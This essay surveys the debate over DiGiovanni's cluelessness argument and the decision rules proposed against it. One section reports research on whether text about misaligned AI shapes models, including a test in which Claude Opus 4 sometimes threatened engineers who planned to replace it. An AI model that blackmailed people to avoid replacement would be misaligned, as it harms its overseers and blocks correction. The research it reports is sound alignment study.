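DiGiovanni doubts that the short timescale helps much. If AI compresses a century of technological change into ten years, people today may be no better able to foresee those years than an altruist in 1900 was to foresee the year 2000. The value of each outcome is also vague, which matters even when the work goes well. He imagines a project that moves 10 percentage points of probability from a rogue future to a benevolent one, and 1 point from a rogue future to a malevolent one. Suppose benevolent humans would be better than rogue AIs by just 0.01, while malevolent humans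 would be worse than rogue AIs by 0.5. The gain is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. To rule out a net loss, one has to know that the advantage of benevolent humans over rogue AIs is more than a tenth of the disadvantage of malevolent humans. Many people would say they know this, and the example gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Did early warnings about AI backfire?

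The early warnings about dangerous AI are DiGiovanni's main example from AI safety of a project that seemed good but may have backfired. Besides encouraging people to found AI companies, the warnings may have increased excitement about AI that acts on its own. If making AI more capable is easier than making it safe, and attracts more people, these effects could outweigh the warnings' benefits. One forum participant doubted that this was a reversal, and guessed that most of those involved had always thought their warnings might do net harm.

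The warnings may also have entered the text that AI systems learn from. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) raised the worry that a model trained on descriptions of misaligned AI might behave like the AI described. Researchers have since tested this.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text. They then described situations to the models and asked which of two actions, one aligned and one misaligned, an AI assistant would take. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The figure was 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and 51% when they added documents about AIs behaving badly. But the added documents made no difference on questions they did not cover.

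Language models then go through post-training, which turns them into assistants. Afterwards, the model trained on the extra documents about bad behaviour was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, though the researchers found lasting harm when they added such documents only late in the initial training. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers trained a larger model on the same documents. The harm mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason through problems, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests. The model trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

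Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests the opposite. In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it. Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) adds that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations. When the model had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

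So text about AI can affect how a model behaves, especially where later training leaves gaps. But none of these experiments separates the effect of warnings about AI risk from that of fiction and other discussion. Later training can also override the effect of earlier text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about a set of rules for dispatching trading ships. The model followed the rules 90% of the time when they conflicted with profit. When 2% of the examples in its later training favoured profit, this fell to 13%. The experiment tested an invented motive rather than talk of AI catastrophe, but it suggests that a modest amount of later training could undo the influence of such talk. AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, accepts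 that such talk can influence models but considers it unlikely to be a major cause of real models' behaviour.

On this evidence, early warnings probably did little harm through training data. The experiments support DiGiovanni in one respect, since few people would have predicted that training a model on text about misaligned AI could make it behave better. They also show that researchers can estimate how much a suspected side effect matters. The warnings' effect on AI companies may be much larger, and it is harder to study because nobody can rerun the 2010s without the warnings to see who would have built advanced AI, and how carefully.

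### Leaving the decision to better-informed successors

Someone who can't tell today which projects help might try to put future altruists in a better position to decide. One way is to gain influence, for instance by building a movement, spreading good values or taking part in decisions about advanced AI. DiGiovanni objects that this requires pushing many parts of society in the right direction at once. For example, helping the United States develop advanced AI before China might strengthen liberal democracy, but it could also make misalignment more likely by intensifying the race.

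Saving money or quietly doing research seems much safer. One participant in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an August 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, found it hard to believe that we have no reason even to learn more. Knowledge and resources are useful for almost any goal, so they should be useful to an altruist too.

DiGiovanni grants that research could lead to projects that our successors will have good reason to support, but he asks whether doing the research is better by our own standards now. Someone who saves her money may encourage others to save money they would otherwise have spent on something urgent and valuable. Research could also lead her to choose a cautious project that is better than doing nothing but incomparable with the bold one she would otherwise have pursued, in which case the research would have given her no impartial advantage.

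He admits that such side effects may look like nitpicking, and his examples don't suggest that they are nearly as large as the benefits. Private research is therefore one of the better candidates for an exception to his conclusion. In *AMA*, he said that we are clueless mostly because we haven't yet developed the relevant theory. If so, trying to develop it is an obvious step, even if he can't say that it is better than not trying.

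Simulations that dan.pandori submitted in 2026 address this question. Claude Fable 5, an AI model, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori checked them. One simulation offers ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. Agents learn about a project by trying it. Over 500 rounds, an agent with exact credences scored about 661 on average. An agent with imprecise credences that picked at random among incomparable options scored about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. Another agent took the safe option whenever it couldn't compare the projects. It never tried a project in 300 runs, so it learned nothing and scored 0. In a separate simulation of single decisions without feedback, best guesses did no better than coin flips, as DiGiovanni would expect.

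In the simulation closest to research, an agent chooses between a familiar field, which yields 1 per round, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar field yields 2 per round if it is favourable, but if it is harmful, the agent loses 50 on entering and then returns to the familiar one. Over 500 rounds, exploring has the higher expected value as long as the probability of a favourable field is above 0.09. An agent whose credence that the field is favourable ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore explore, even under the maximality rule.

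DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, only denied that impartial altruism gives a reason to prefer anything else to it. He also said that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse a verdict, and that nobody knows how many rounds there will be. On the essay's own figures, a 15% chance of a favourable field makes exploring worthwhile only if there are at least 290 rounds, so an agent that thinks there might be either 100 or 500 can't compare the options. The simulation also lets an agent withdraw after a fixed loss, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be permanent.

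In response, dan.pandori said that more information should at least rule out some actions, and asked what could happen tomorrow to convince DiGiovanni that we can know the long-term consequences of what we do. This is a fair challenge, because although DiGiovanni allows that much more evidence and better theories could end our cluelessness, a critic needs to know what partial progress would look like.

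### Careers and funding

DiGiovanni's argument gives no impartial reason to leave AI safety or stop funding it, because those actions also have unknown consequences. A researcher may still have other reasons to stay, such as a wish to protect the people she loves. But if DiGiovanni is right, she can't justify her choice by saying that it makes the total consequences better. Nor can a funder justify moving money from global health to AI safety that way. If some set of projects can be justified despite unawareness, DiGiovanni doubts that it would look much like what effective altruists support now.

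For readers who reject the argument, DiGiovanni thinks the practical lesson depends on which premise they reject:

- Someone who rejects the normative premise may think it is enough for an action to have good consequences once we set aside those we are clueless about. This arguably favours causes with near-term benefits over most work on the long-run future.
- Someone who rejects the conceptual premise, and thinks we should always form a best guess, has to include strange considerations such as alien civilisations in that guess. Several writers have argued that reducing the risk of human extinction still comes out ahead, but DiGiovanni wants them to spell this out much more carefully.
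- Someone who accepts both of those premises but thinks that cautious steps escape the empirical one should take those steps, for example by saving resources until the situation is clearer. That wouldn't justify the many popular projects whose case depends on arbitrary guesses.

He also suggests research that doesn't require accepting his conclusion. Forecasters could compare how well their methods work in fields where major new considerations turn up rarely and in fields where they turn up often. If a method kept working as these discoveries became more frequent, forecasters would have more reason to trust its predictions about what happens after superintelligence.

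## Challenges to the decision rule and proposals for acting anyway

The EA Forum announced an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument on 19 June 2026. The grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures offered $5,000 for the three best essays and up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a promising new way of acting despite cluelessness (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026, *Announcing*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni, and Clifton, who is Macroscopic's grants director and often writes with DiGiovanni. They received 76 essays but did not award the large prize, which remains open, because no essay had significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

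### Are some actions plainly better?

Mogensen, like Chappell, has objected that some actions obviously have better total consequences than others, so one of the premises must be false. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can see directly whether one action is better overall. That depends on the balance of all the possible consequences, which he thinks are too complex for anyone to trust an intuition about the result.

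This reply explains why some examples feel more decisive than they are. Most people are certain that they shouldn't kick a puppy, but they would be just as certain if they had never thought about the far future. During the competition, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested a cleaner case, in which you and a puppy are trapped in a box that will implode in ten seconds. DiGiovanni agreed that he probably wouldn't be clueless about kicking the puppy there, but he couldn't think of a real choice like it.

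In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell proposes a principle that would apply to real choices. He thinks an action's visible, short-run value positively predicts its long-run value, so saving a life is more likely to do good than harm in the long run. A commenter replied that humans currently cause farmed animals enormous suffering, yet Chappell doesn't conclude that human extinction would be good. If the principle is only one consideration among many, he still has to weigh it against the others.

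Chappell also argues that consequences we know nothing about give us no reason either way, so they don't count against the reasons we do know about. He cites an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which you find two holidays incomparable even with $20 added to one of them. A ticket for each holiday is in a separate closed bag, and you don't know which ticket is in which bag. One bag also holds $20. Hare argues that you should take the bag with the money, although you know you will find the contents of the two bags incomparable once you look inside.

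Hare's example shows that we needn't always defer to someone who knows more facts. But DiGiovanni's idealised self has only our evidence. It wouldn't know which ticket is in which bag either, so it would take the money too. The example works because the bags are otherwise exactly alike, and DiGiovanni denies that the unknown effects of real actions are balanced this way. Chappell grants that matters are less straightforward when we can see considerations on both sides and don't know how to weigh them.

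### Thornley's coin flip

Thornley won first prize with an essay that accepts imprecise credences and argues that they still justify some c-preferences. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from his essay:

| Action | EV under the first distribution | EV under the second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 4 | 4 |

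Under the maximality rule, A, B and C are incomparable with one another. But someone could also flip a fair coin and do A on heads and B on tails. The expected value of this plan is the average of A's and B's, which is 4 under each distribution. This is always higher than C's expected value, so c-preferring the plan to C is justified.

So if lotteries count as actions, at least one c-preference is justified in a case like this, contrary to DiGiovanni's claim. Thornley presents this as a gap between the premises and the conclusion. One could also say that the empirical premise is false, since it covers every pair of actions.

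In Thornley's own example, you have no idea whether some proposition is true, and your credence in it ranges from below 1% to above 99%. You can take a bet that saves 100 lives if it is true, take a bet that saves 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Flipping a coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation under every distribution. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save the one life even if you had no coin to flip. If so, the normative premise is false as well, because neither bet alone is better than saving the one life under every distribution.

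He then generalises the result. He calls an action nowhere-optimal if it doesn't have the highest expected value under any distribution in the representor. A theorem guarantees that some lottery over the other actions beats it under all of them, if the representor includes every weighted average of its distributions. The condition matters because if C in the table were worth 5 under both distributions, it still wouldn't be best under either, but no lottery between A and B would beat it under both. If the representor also includes the even average of the two distributions, A and B are each worth 4 under that average, so C is best there and isn't nowhere-optimal.

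Thornley thinks we can recognise many nowhere-optimal actions without finding the lottery that beats them. For example, a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is the best available action only if it is better than giving $4.99 and better than giving $5.01. It is hard to see how reflecting on our present evidence could lead us to believe that. He calls this the "flanking variants" test and concludes that some lottery is better than giving $5.

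An action that is uniquely best under some distribution avoids this objection. Every alternative, including every lottery, does worse under that distribution, so we can't be justified in c-preferring any of them. Thornley advises avoiding nowhere-optimal actions and choosing one that is uniquely best under some distribution. To find one, we can take the probabilities we would give if forced to name numbers and use them to maximise expected value. He wrote that this brings us almost back to where we began, though he later accepted that this may have been an overstatement. Someone who follows his rule can say that her choice is permissible, but not that it is the best one.

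A commenter pointed out a gap in the flanking test. If a cent makes no difference to expected value, $5 is never better than both of its neighbours, but it may tie with them for best, in which case it isn't nowhere-optimal. Another commenter asked whether any donation could pass the test. Thornley replied that giving away all one's money might, because nobody can give more, but he admitted that even this could fail if compared with giving the money a millisecond earlier or later.

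Clifton calls the argument neat but doubts that we can tell the two kinds of action apart in real life, where the number of possible plans is enormous. He also dislikes being required to prefer the coin flip to C, because the preference disappears when the coin lands. If it lands heads, the person is left with A, which is incomparable with C. Thornley answers that his rule never tells anyone to choose a lottery, and that anyone who rejects the preference must give up a plausible principle, such as that an action is better if it has a higher expected value under every distribution.

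Clifton remains unpersuaded mainly because he thinks being best under one distribution is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He wouldn't let such support override other moral views. Thornley's rule also permits both choices if each is uniquely best under some distribution, so it wouldn't settle most questions that divide altruists.

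### Vinding's degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, shared second prize. Like Lewis, he objects that under maximality a single distribution can prevent one action from counting as better than another. Suppose an action might prevent a group of beings from being tortured for life, but under one distribution it adds a nanosecond of torture. Under maximality, the action is incomparable with doing nothing. A tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would make the action strictly better.

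Vinding thinks one action can be better than another to a degree. If one is better under every distribution, it is fully better. Otherwise, he suggests comparing the midpoints of their ranges of expected value, though he presents this only as an example of a graded rule:

Degree to which A is better than B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

Suppose A's range is [−1, 9] and B's is [−2, 2], and neither is better under every distribution. Their midpoints, 4 and 0, differ by 4, and their half-widths, 5 and 2, sum to 7, so A is better to degree 4/7, or about 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1.

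If a project saves one life now and its long-run effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000 lives, then under the formula it is better than doing nothing to degree 1/1,000. Vinding accepts that we may be unable to tell which action is better when the degree is close to 0. Many near-term charities would have a degree that low if their long-run effects are as large and as uncertain as DiGiovanni thinks. Vinding places more hope in research on how to compare actions, and in building up money and capable people for later use. He would support such strategies in proportion to how well justified they are.

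Mogensen took the worries about maximality seriously but wasn't sure how to understand a graded answer to the yes-or-no question of whether one should prefer A to B. Clifton thinks the boundaries of our representors are so fuzzy that we couldn't say whether A is better even to some degree. DiGiovanni has the same worry. When he tries to weigh a strategy's total consequences, he sees no reason to think the top of its range is further from zero than the bottom. Vinding replies that the arguments for research and saving resources are stronger than those against. If he is right, a graded rule could favour these strategies where maximality does not, but he still has to show that their side effects don't make the balance unclear.

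Clifton's other objection is that the midpoint formula violates independence, the principle that consequences common to both actions shouldn't affect the comparison. Vinding gave an example himself, with four distributions:

| Prospect | Expected values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | [−1, 1] |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | [−2, 0] |
| Background Z | −1, −1, 1, 1 | [−1, 1] |
| A with Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | [−2, 0] |
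| B with Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | [−1, 1] |

A is better than B to degree 1/2, but B is better than A to degree 1/2 once the same background, Z, is added to both. Vinding thinks this could be reasonable, since the background changes the range of totals we might expect. But Z could be the welfare of a distant civilisation that neither action affects, and it would be strange if that determined which charity to support.

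Clifton would instead try the midpoint of the differences between A and B under each distribution. Adding Z leaves those differences unchanged. But this rule can rank three actions in a circle, with each better than the next.

### Setting aside the effects we are clueless about

Under bracketing, we still use the maximality rule to judge which total consequences are better, but we base our choice on only some of those consequences. Clifton sketched an early version in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* in February 2025. If we have no principled way of comparing the long-run reasons for and against an action, we might decide based on the reasons we can compare. DiGiovanni calls this Clifton's "Option 3".

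Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé turned the idea into a formal theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which returns to the choice between malaria nets and a sick child's wish. In their example, saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The probability of running out is 0.3 after granting the wish, but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after providing the nets, because saving lives might increase the population.

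The wish has an expected value of 1 + (0.3 × −100) + (0.7 × 50) = 6. The expected value of the nets ranges from −60 to 15, so the two donations are incomparable. If we set aside future generations, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

There are two ways to decide what to set aside. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, drops everyone for whom we can't say which action is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom we can compare the combined effects. If these groups disagree about which action is better, it gives no ranking. Both methods favour the nets here, but they come apart in another case from the paper, where we have no idea which of two states of the world is real:

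| Action and state | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, state 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, state 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, state 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, state 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

B has the better total in either state. But we can't say which action is better for the second person or for the third, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both and favours A, which is better for the first person by one unit. The paper prefers top-down bracketing for this reason.

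The pseudonymous writer Impartial Partially, whose essay shared second prize with Vinding's, defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. If one person has a complaint against B and nobody has a complaint against A, the total gives us no reason to override that person. Mogensen replied that we could give the name "Twiggy" to whoever would get 20 if we chose B. Choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so Twiggy has a complaint against A. Whether anyone has a complaint therefore depends on how we identify people across possible outcomes.

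The same difficulty affects the donation. It was easy to set future generations aside when we treated them as a single beneficiary. Suppose instead that the nets would benefit one future group by between 1 and 100 and harm another by between 1 and 100 (these figures are not from the paper). We now know which donation is better for each group, so bottom-up bracketing keeps both groups. The overall advantage of the nets then ranges from 9 + 1 − 100 = −90 to 9 + 100 − 1 = 108, and we are clueless again. Top-down bracketing doesn't help, because the nets are better for one of the largest comparable groups and worse for another.

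The paper suggests dividing up effects by region of space and time instead of by person, but Clifton thinks neither option is very good. If there is a good way to divide them, bracketing would probably favour near-term causes, though not all of them, because we are most clueless about the far future. Clifton gives the example of a campaign to reduce meat-eating, which helps farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals that suffer, so there are reasons both for and against running it.

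Some philosophers object that bracketing treats incomparable effects as if they were tied. The paper answers that a person for whom neither action is better gives us no reason to choose either. This is a coherent rule for choosing, but it doesn't show that the nets have better total consequences.

### Setting aside whole moral views

In October 2025, DiGiovanni proposed a different use of bracketing in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*. He applies it to normative views, each of which combines a moral theory with principles about belief and choice. If impartial altruism with imprecise credences gives no verdict on an action, we set that view aside and decide by the other views we find plausible.

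Suppose a donor gives impartial altruism a weight of 0.9 and gives 0.1 to the view that she should do the most good for people she can identify. On the paper's figures, the advantage of the nets ranges from −66 to 9 under the first view and is 9 under the second. The weighted total ranges from −58.5 to 9, so she is clueless about the decision as a whole. If she brackets out the first view, she should choose the nets. In the same way, she can follow her conscience and not kick a puppy even if she has no idea how the kick would affect the far future.

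DiGiovanni thinks views are a more natural unit than people or places here, because moral uncertainty is already about how to weigh one view against another. But there may be more than one way to count views. Kuutti Lappalainen, who also entered the competition, imagined an engineer who must decide whether to leak a dangerous design flaw to the press or report it internally. Both actions are permissible if she treats virtue ethics as one view, but only one is permissible if she splits it into a view that puts honesty first and another that puts loyalty first, and divides consequentialism as well.

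A longtermist might appeal again to the wager on exact credences, but DiGiovanni finds the reasons for bracketing more compelling than those for exact credences. He concludes that his proposal plausibly favours near-term causes, at least for career choice. But he thinks that if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed strategic advice, we should give the advice that longtermist views recommend, because doing so would sacrifice little by near-term standards.

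### Helping strangers

Some reasons to help people may not depend on total consequences. Vinding points out that we would rightly help a stranger in torment without knowing whether this improves the world overall. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni says he shares this intuition in everyday cases but isn't sure that he endorses it. A special relationship gives us a reason to put a friend first, but a stranger's suffering matters because suffering is bad wherever it happens, so it seems arbitrary to care more about strangers who are nearby.

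He would extend the intuition to a charitable project only if we have good reason to expect that it helps a natural category of beings overall, and if it doesn't have large, unclear effects on others whose welfare is about as easy to foresee. He thinks research on killing farmed invertebrates more humanely meets these conditions. In his view, the case for vegan advocacy is weaker because of its effects on wild animals, and current projects to prevent human extinction or the suffering of digital minds don't qualify. He finds it "suspiciously convenient" when people give up their original justification for a project and then discover another that supports the same work.

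### DiGiovanni's position since the competition

DiGiovanni still accepts his conclusion. During the competition week, someone asked whether he had ever done anything he should have c-preferred to the alternative, such as thinking a little more about how a project might backfire. He said he thought not, because any action's side effects on a cosmic scale dwarf its intended effects.

He later published a list of common misunderstandings of his view. He denies that the balance of impartial reasons favours donating to an effective charity, not that there are such reasons to donate, so a critic can't refute him by pointing to one good reason. His main worry is about consequences that we can foresee in outline but about which our evidence is ambiguous, rather than consequences of which we know nothing. If he is right, Chappell can't dismiss the unseen consequences as giving us no guidance, and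 defenders of bracketing can't justify setting them aside just by saying that we have no information about them.

He also says his argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to an idealised self, so Thornley's objection to the normative premise may not be enough to defeat it. The coin flip is still a problem for the claim that no c-preference is ever justified.

In his comments on the competition's winning essays, DiGiovanni said that "Impartial Partially" had made him more favourable to bottom-up bracketing, though he would apply it to moments in people's lives instead of whole people. He remains pessimistic that the best-supported versions of bracketing will guide action.
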